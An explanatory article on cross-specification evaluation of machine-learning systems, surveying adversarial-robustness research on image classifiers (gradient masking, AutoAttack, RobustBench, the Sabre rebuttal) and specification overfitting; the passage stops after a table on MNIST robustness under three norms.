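# Cross-specification evaluation: testing one requirement in several formulations

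## What is cross-specification evaluation, and what problem does it address?

Cross-specification evaluation means measuring one property of an AI system in several ways and reporting all the results. Researchers use it for properties they cannot observe directly, such as robustness or fairness. They have to measure such a property through a proxy, for example a classifier's accuracy under one kind of attack, and they often train and select systems using that same proxy. The score can then rise without the property improving. Measuring the property with a second proxy may help researchers notice when this happens.

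For example, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to withstand an attacker who may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under that attack, the network classified 91.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. Tramèr and Boneh then gave the attacker the option of leaving the brightness unchanged and instead rotating the digit by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels. With both options available, the trained network's accuracy fell to 0.2%. The ordinary network again scored 0.0%, so the training gave almost no protection against rotations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network with the same kind of training had 71.0% accuracy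 under the pixel attack and 8.7% once the attacker could also rotate and shift the images.

The two figures together support at most the conclusion that the training made the network resistant to one kind of pixel noise. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the training had made the network robust.

### From a requirement to something measurable

Software engineers were writing about this gap in the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. This is a requirement, a condition on the world outside the machine, but the turnstile's computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. The engineers therefore need a specification, a condition on only the events that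 the computer shares with its surroundings. Here, the specification is roughly to keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes. This works because visitors must push the barrier to get in. If they climbed over it instead, they could enter without paying even though the computer still met its specification.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

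$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that one can deduce the requirement R from the specification S together with E, the facts about the environment. His example there is a lift. The software has no direct access to the position of the car. It can switch the motor, and a sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches short of a floor. If the software cuts the motor at that moment, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, but only because this particular car coasts for 8 inches. A car that coasted for ten would stop in the wrong place with the same flawless software.

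Nobody can write out E in this way for an image classifier. A developer who takes 91.4% accuracy under pixel noise as a sign of robustness is assuming something about the disturbances that will occur in use, and has no list of them to check the assumption against.

A further difficulty is that nobody can count robustness or fairness, whereas a guard at the zoo gate could check the turnstile by counting visitors. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such properties unobservable theoretical constructs, a concept social scientists have long used for things like intelligence and socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer a construct from what they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related. For example, they may use income to infer socioeconomic status, or changes in pupils' test scores to infer a teacher's effectiveness. These assumptions can fail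 because of a small detail. The paper cites a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which measured a claimant's income over a rolling one-month window. Two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall in the same window, and the system would then cut the benefit as if the claimant earned £2,000 a month.

Repeating a measurement does not cure an error of this sort, as their example of a person's height makes clear. Suppose each reading is the true height plus some error:

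$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

The average of many height readings approaches the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero. But the heights people give on dating websites tend to be too high, and averaging a thousand more of them would not correct that error. In the same way, Tramèr and Boneh would have learned nothing about rotations from testing ten thousand more digits under the same pixel attack.

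A measurement of a different kind can expose the error. Social scientists call this check convergent validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, summarises it as correlation with other measurements of the same construct. Cross-specification evaluation applies much the same idea to AI systems.

Writers on AI safety use different terms for these levels. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "ideal specification" for what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug quickly without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps a reward for keeping a certain distance from other objects and a penalty for slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the robot then does. The ideal specification corresponds to Jackson's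 requirement. The design specification is a training objective, whereas in work on evaluation "specification" also covers tests the system was not trained on.

### How researchers measure robustness to attack

Robustness to attack has unusually exact definitions, most of which appear in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. A threat model specifies the adversary that a defence should withstand: its goals (any error or one particular error), knowledge (full access to the model or only the ability to query it) and capabilities (the changes it may make to an input).

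For images, researchers usually count an altered image as a successful attack if the model gets it wrong and it lies within some small distance ε of the original. They can measure this distance in different ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which was limited to 0.3 in the MNIST case. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels drastically. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 71.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit kept only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between the two kinds of limit. In other fields, distance may not matter. Someone disguising a malicious program can change any amount of it as long as it still does its damage.

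With a threat model in place, one can define robustness as the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

For each input x in the data, with true label y, the formula takes the highest loss L that the model f incurs on any altered version x′ within distance ε of x. It then averages these losses over the data. If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average is the share of inputs on which the adversary can cause an error, which Tramèr and Boneh call the adversarial error rate.

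The trouble lies in the "max". There are far too many altered versions of an image to try them all, so researchers use an attack, a procedure that searches for adversarial examples within the threat model. One simple attack takes a single step:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

It uses the model's parameters θ to compute whether a brighter or a darker value for each pixel would raise the loss, then moves the pixel the full distance ε in that direction. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats both attacks as approximations of the inner maximum. The paper also describes adversarial training, the method behind the 91.4%, in which the developer replaces ordinary training examples with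 attacked ones so that the model learns from inputs that would otherwise have fooled it.

Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. This figure can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it, because the attack may miss the worst altered image. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal, since a defender would have to show that no attack succeeds. Random trials are of little help. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Carlini and colleagues ask instead for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence, and they think that tests without them have very limited value.

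A figure for robust accuracy can therefore mislead in two ways. The attack may miss changes that the threat model permits, or the threat model may exclude changes that will occur in use. The MNIST network failed in the second way. Carlini and colleagues say that stepping outside a threat model is useful but does not break the defence, because its makers never claimed to withstand that sort of change. This seems right. The rotations disprove the unqualified claim that the network is robust, but not the claim that it withstands pixel changes of up to 0.3.

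The narrow test is still useful. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel distance match real threats poorly, but they consider it almost certain that a model which fails under such limits will also fail under more realistic conditions. On that view, a bad score is evidence that the model fails the requirement, even if a good score would be little evidence that it meets it.

### Specification overfitting

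In their survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (*Artificial Intelligence Review*, December 2024), Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues combine Jackson's distinction with Jacobs and Wallach's account of constructs and ask what happens when developers optimise the specification.

They divide specifications by whether the test cases or the metric expresses the property. In an example-based specification, the test cases express it. People may write these by hand, as crowdworkers did for CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences that express or violate stereotypes. A template or another model may also generate them, or researchers may select them from existing data, for example by training on small graphs and testing on large ones. In their survey, researchers most often perturbed existing examples, as they do when measuring robust accuracy under attack. In a metric-based specification,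 the calculation expresses the property, so ordinary test data is enough. Demographic parity, one of many fairness metrics, compares how often a system gives a positive prediction to members of different groups. Robustness can also be measured with a metric, such as the average size of the smallest change that causes the model to make an error.

This difference affects how much work it takes to test a second formulation. A developer can compute a dozen fairness metrics from one file of predictions, but each new attack requires new examples and another run of the model.

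Roth and colleagues define specification overfitting as improving a system's score on a specification's metric while making the system worse at its main task or on other specifications. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model has learned the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data. Here, the developer has tuned the system to the quirks of a test. Roth and colleagues expect the incentive to do this to grow as regulation turns broad principles into standard metrics.

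Read literally, the definition hardly covers the MNIST network, because nothing of note got worse. Its accuracy was 99.1% on unaltered digits, against 99.4% for the ordinary network, and it was marginally better on rotated digits. Its developer should worry that it improved by 91 points under one formulation but only a fifth of a point under another. This is narrow adaptation, which is improvement on one formulation of a requirement that does not reflect improvement in the requirement itself. It is easy to overlook because it can occur without any visible loss elsewhere.

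Detecting either problem depends on what the researchers chose to report, and Roth and colleagues sort evaluation schemes on that basis. The last column gives the number of papers from their survey in each class.

| Class of evaluation | What the researchers report | Papers (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| No overfitting analysis | At most one specification and one score for the main task | 26 |
| Cross-specification analysis | Two or more specifications | 42 |
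| Task performance analysis | The main task in more depth, for example accuracy on the worst-served subgroup or on additional test sets | 4 |
| Comprehensive analysis | Two or more specifications, and the main task in depth | 2 |

A paper that reports both a specification and the main task score is still classified as "no analysis" because an average can hide differences between cases. If a system improves slightly on common cases but gets much worse on rare ones, the overall score may not change.

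### Two meanings of "cross-specification"

The second class in the table covers two different practices. A researcher may report results for several formulations of one requirement, such as a classifier's robustness under several types of attack. Or a researcher may report results for different requirements, such as robustness to unfamiliar data and calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Roth and colleagues distinguish the two, writing that alternative formulations guard against narrow adaptation, while different requirements reveal harmful interactions between goals.

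A poor second result means something different depending on whether it measures another requirement or another formulation of the same one. Suppose training improves a classifier's score under one attack but worsens its calibration. The gain in robustness may be real, and the developer has learned that it came with worse calibration. Now suppose the score improves under one attack but stays at zero under another. That casts doubt on whether robustness improved at all. Only a comparison between formulations of the same requirement can raise this doubt, and in its narrower sense cross-specification evaluation means only that comparison.

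It is sometimes hard to tell whether two specifications express the same requirement or different ones. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who seem to disagree about how to measure fairness often disagree about what fairness is. Two fairness metrics may therefore look like formulations of one requirement when they actually specify two. A milder form of the same question arises for robustness, where someone has to decide whether the requirement covers a rotated digit.

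### What the survey found, and what it leaves open

The counts in the table come from papers that Roth and colleagues found through DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They searched the main conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision and language processing by keyword in December 2022 and August 2023, and found 1,172 papers from 2018 onwards. They judged 442 to be relevant from their abstracts. They then kept the five most cited papers for each year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else), which left 79, and dropped five of these after a full reading.

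In 62 of the remaining 74 papers, the researchers tried to improve a specification as well as measure it. Overfitting could arise only in these 62, and 16 of them contained no analysis that could have revealed it. In 59 of the 74 papers, the researchers gave no recommendation on how to use the specification in developing a system, and Roth and colleagues found concrete advice in only one.

The survey found cross-specification results in 42 papers, a majority of its sample, but it used a single code for both meanings of the term, so the counts don't show how many of the 42 compared formulations of the same requirement. Some of the papers also didn't try to improve anything. CheckList, a suite of behavioural tests for language-processing systems, is in the cross-specification class because it reports many specifications, but it only examined existing systems, so there was no adaptation for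 a result on a second specification to detect.

Reporting two scores is also weaker than testing for narrow adaptation. If a developer trained against both attacks, or chose the final model by its score on both, good results may only show that the model adapted narrowly to each. The survey did not record whether the second specification was used in development, although Roth and colleagues recommend evaluation schemes that hold some metrics out. A missing analysis is not evidence of a bad method. The 16 papers may well contain real improvements in robustness or fairness, but readers have no way to tell whether they do.

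The choice of papers also limits the result. Citation counts favour prominent work, so the sample represents influential papers better than typical ones. The sample also stops at July 2023, and practice may have improved or worsened since then.

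## How can a model resist one attack without being robust?

A model can look robust because an attack failed to find the changes that would fool it. The rotated digits that fooled Tramèr and Boneh's network lay outside its threat model, so 91.4% remained a reasonable score for pixel noise. Other scores are wrong even for changes that the threat model permits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness scale and searched in runs of 100 small steps. The network classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

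### What a failed attack leaves open

The score under an attack A has two parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = R + m_A$$

R is the true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. The second part, m_A, is the share of images for which some permitted change would cause an error but the attack doesn't find it. Since m_A cannot be negative, the score is an upper bound on R. A score of 89% may mean that R is 89%, or that R is zero and the attack missed the errors on 89% of the images.

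Researchers can rarely compute R. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows. It is feasible for very small networks, and *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) computed R exactly for a small MNIST network with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The network had 97.53% accuracy under a strong attack, but R was 96.8%, so the attack had missed about 0.7% of the images. With changes of up to 0.3, the calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time.

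Some methods can also prove a lower bound on R. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds are often far below the true value, especially if the developer did not train the model with the proof in mind. For most models, then, the only evidence is a list of failed attacks, and an evaluator has to ask why they failed.

### How training can spoil an attack

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how a very small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The single-step attack described earlier, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient only once, at the original image. This works if the loss keeps rising over the whole step. Developers have often wanted to train on FGSM images because making them takes little compute, but this training can go wrong in several ways.

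One way is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues (2016) discovered in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. A model trained on images altered by FGSM, a single-step attack, correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM-altered ones. This happens because FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change each pixel, so the pattern it adds carries information about the label, which the model can learn to use. To detect this, one can build a second version of the attack that doesn't use the true label. If the model correctly classifies images altered by the first version but misclassifies those altered by the second, the label has leaked. Kurakin and colleagues recommend that any single-step attacks used for testing be ones that don't use the true label.

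Removing the label does not solve the whole problem, because the attack also depends on the model's gradient, and training changes the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) writes the goal of single-step training as

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(h(x^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big)\right]$$

where h is the model and the argument of h is the image that FGSM makes from x. The developer hopes to reach a model that has no fooling image anywhere near x. But the loss in this formula is just as low if fooling images exist and the single step happens to miss them. The paper calls this outcome a degenerate minimum, and it offers a telling piece of evidence that training does reach it. When FGSM attacked the trained models, it produced images that even undefended models found easy to classify. The trained models had therefore done more than get used to FGSM images.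 They had made FGSM worse at producing them.

This is an example of gradient masking. The fooling images still exist within the permitted distance, but the gradient at the original image no longer points towards them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The change can happen suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures a network's accuracy under FGSM and ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD) during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around the thirteenth pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD dropped sharply. At the same moment, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, so a developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement.

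Wong and colleagues had named this catastrophic overfitting a year earlier. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways with a limit of 8/255, then tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
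| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, starting from a random nearby image | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Single-step training can evidently work. With a random starting point and a moderate step size, it came within about five percentage points of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. But small changes in the setup can reduce accuracy under attack from 46% to nothing, and accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show whether this has happened.

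Wong and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of variety. FGSM started from the original image changes each pixel by either zero or the full ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the model learns to fool the attack. The two accounts are compatible, since a network trained only on the far corners of the permitted range could easily develop a misleading gradient inside it. Neither has settled the matter. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews later remedies and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the mechanism. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports the same collapse with another single-step attack.

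The early-stopping result in the second row depends on a second attack, PGD. During training, Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped when it collapsed. This check takes little compute, but because PGD then helps to select the model, it is no longer an independent test of that model.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences mask the gradient, either by design or as a side effect of a component added for another reason. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven relied on this kind of masking, which the paper calls obfuscated gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner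 developed ways around it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the three forms that Athalye and colleagues distinguished. A defence shatters the gradient if it includes an operation, such as rounding, whose gradient is missing or wrong. It makes the gradient stochastic if it randomly alters the network or the input, so that each measurement gives a different direction. If it runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, the gradient may become uselessly large or vanish.

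Attackers have standard ways to handle the first two. An attacker can deal with a rounding step by running the real defence forwards to get its output, then computing the gradient as if the step did nothing. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it works because rounding changes an image only slightly. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker computes the gradient many times and takes the average.

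Evaluators can look for signs of masking before they build such an attack. Carlini and colleagues list several checks in their guide to testing defences. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than a single-step attack. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradient. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, since any image can then become plain grey.

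A failed check is strong evidence that something is wrong with the test, but a passed check is much weaker evidence that the test is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network and found that five commonly used signs of obfuscation do not identify every case. They object to treating those five signs as a sufficient test.

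### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The obvious remedy is an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the defences had become more robust as a result.

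They chose thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. For each defence, they read the paper and its code, guessed why it might be vulnerable, built an attack on that guess and revised the attack when it failed. They kept to the developers' stated threat model. All thirteen defences lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most ended up no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. The developers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked.

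One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, shows how much an attack depends on the details. It keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the defence's designers intended. For defences like this, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that need only the model's outputs.

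Breaking the defences generally required no new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had defeated a different defence in an earlier paper. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could end on an image the model classified correctly. Several had combined their defence with adversarial training but generated the training images with a weak attack, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

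The failure of all thirteen defences shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own developers is weak evidence of robustness, even after peer review. It can't be used to estimate how often defences fail, because the sample was small and Tramèr and colleagues picked it for variety. They don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. They also conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

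### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein took the opposite approach to the same problem by proposing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. They had observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues produced poor evaluations, and they blamed the need to tune each attack by hand.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of its recent moves raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better images, and continues from the best image so far. It maximises the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss in classification, whose gradient is

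$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

Here z_i is the model's raw score for class i and p_i is the probability computed from the scores. If the model is almost certain of the right class, p_y is close to one and the other probabilities are close to zero, so every term is close to zero. The computer may round the result to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without making the model more robust, because it pushes the probabilities towards zero and one but leaves every decision the same. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero almost everywhere. After they divided its scores by a constant, ordinary PGD measured its robustness much more accurately.

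The second attack uses the same search with a loss that avoids this problem. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r-z_y}{a-c}$$

Here r is the highest score of any wrong class, and a and c are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The numerator turns positive as soon as a wrong class overtakes the right one. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the fraction. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

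The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas the first two search for any error within a fixed distance. It uses gradients too, but it has worked on some models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the model's output scores. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds on it.

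The results below, from Croce and Hein, show why the differences matter. They cover four CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of about 8/255. The first network comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the adversarial training paper, and the other three are from Pang, Chan and Xiao, each with colleagues.

| Network | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
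|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The four attacks give similar results on the adversarially trained network, but a different attack fails on each of the others. For example, FAB did not fool Xiao's network on any image the network had classified correctly, while the gradient-free attack came closest to the combined result.

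AutoAttack measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them and thirty points for eight. AutoAttack's result for the remaining model was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also gave lower accuracy for all nine randomised models that Croce and Hein tested, after they adapted the attacks to average over the randomness. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences may mean little, but that cannot explain a drop of thirty points.

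Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack, so they disagree with Tramèr and colleagues less than it seems. A fixed set of attacks can expose many bad defences with little effort. A low score is conclusive evidence that a model isn't robust, but when the score is high, an attack designed for that model might still succeed more often.

### RobustBench

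RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers, working independently of the people who submit the models, run the four attacks in sequence and give each one only the images that the previous ones failed to break. In 2021, it included evaluations of more than 120 models. The top entry for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best entries still used variants of adversarial training.

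The organisers exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Such models tend to make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, and no standard test for them is reliable. The organisers accept that excluding them may bias the ranking.

They also worry that developers will adapt new defences to AutoAttack, and invite anyone to submit results from adaptive attacks. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. For the top entry in 2021 it was 66.56%, almost the same as the AutoAttack figure. The difference was much larger for Xiao's network. Because Square Attack had worked so well on it, Croce and colleagues reran the attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever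 Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached.

### Sabre

An ineffective defence could still pass peer review years after these tools became available. Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. Carlini (2024) re-examined Sabre in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* and found no measurable robustness.

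The published figures already failed the basic checks. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% with no attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD, so measured accuracy rose as the attack got stronger. The paper also claimed about 92.66% accuracy with changes of up to 0.5, which are large enough for an attacker to turn any image grey.

The cause was a single line in the evaluation code. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a cruder approximation. After Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. It fell to 0% when he used 100 attack steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

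Diallo and Patras accepted this result and then changed the code three times. The first revision rounded the pixel values, using a function whose gradient pointed the wrong way. Carlini added BPDA back to his attack, which then succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with their code. On MNIST, where the revision turned every pixel black or white, his attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with a published 13% for that kind of rounding without Sabre. The second revision rounded in a way that made the gradient zero, and appeared to give 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini left the rounding out while searching for adversarial images and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. With the third revision, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps, accuracy fell to 4%.

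Diallo and Patras replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and that they considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. They also suggested that accuracy rose under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise. That might explain a small rise, but the robustness claim still fails, because a corrected attack succeeds on every image. Their definition of an adaptive attack matters more, because robustness to a fixed list of attacks is a much weaker property than robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. Carlini notes that hundreds of papers already achieve the weaker property.

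### The case against long lists of attacks

Diallo and Patras tested Sabre with five types of attack, including AutoAttack. Carlini objected that several were nearly identical and that the paper included no gradient-free test, although AutoAttack as published contains one. He and his colleagues had already made the first point in their 2019 guide, where they warn against a massive table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence. For example, PGD differs from an older method only by adding a random first step. A masked gradient that misleads one will almost certainly mislead the other, so the second result adds hardly any information. Carlini and colleagues prefer a shorter table of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence.

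Adding an attack can only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, but a long list of attacks can still mislead readers. They may take ten failed attacks for ten pieces of evidence when all ten failed for the same reason. A long list also takes effort that could have gone into a single attack on the defence's weak point. AutoAttack meets half of the recommendation, since its four attacks differ in kind but nobody tunes them to the model.

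The guide also advises against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known. Training has tuned the model to resist that attack in particular, so the attack is probably no longer the strongest against that model.

Even a well-chosen list of attacks depends on each one working as its inventors intended. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested this with AttackBench, which compares attacks under the same computing budget. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each network, they plotted how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and combined the best results from all the attacks into one curve. An attack's "optimality" measures how close it comes to that curve, with 100% for a perfect match.

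The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss, and advise evaluators to audit the code before relying on it. Two papers that name the same attack may therefore have run tests of very different strength. The benchmark's reference curve comes from the attacks it compares, so if they all miss the same images that fool the model, an attack can score 100% and still overstate the model's robustness.

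## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to others, but usually only in part, and training against one kind can make a model easier to fool with another. Sabre and similar defences looked robust because their evaluators searched poorly among the changes that the threat model allowed. Even a perfect search would not show how a model handles changes that the threat model excludes, which a real attacker may make. Researchers study robustness to those changes by varying the threat model, which means testing a different specification.

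### The geometry of pixel limits

Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, researchers often limit an attacker by the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length of a change. For a change δ to an image with d values, the three norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 length of this change is

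$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

This faint noise has an ℓ2 norm more than three times 0.5, a common ℓ2 limit for these photographs. But an attacker with that limit may change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times 8/255, so each limit allows changes that the other forbids. The same is true of an ℓ1 limit of 12, which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) used for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

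| Limit | Largest change if spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 each | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | about 2.3/255 each | 127.5/255 |
| ℓ1 of 12 | about 1/255 each | 255/255, the whole scale |

A little robustness carries over by arithmetic alone, because every change satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

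A model that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 8/255, because the first set of changes includes the second, but this is only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit. Conversely, full robustness at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255. Any robustness beyond these small guarantees depends on what the model has learned, and researchers have to measure it experimentally.

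### One digit classifier under three limits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, examined a published network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They ran many attacks for each of three norms, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0, and kept whichever worked best on each image. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker alters, regardless of how much each one changes. The table gives accuracy for this network and for two comparison networks with no adversarial training, an ordinary one and one that turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image.

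| Attacker's limit | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network | Black-and-white network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 64% |
| ℓ2 of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 3% |
| ℓ0 of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 38% |

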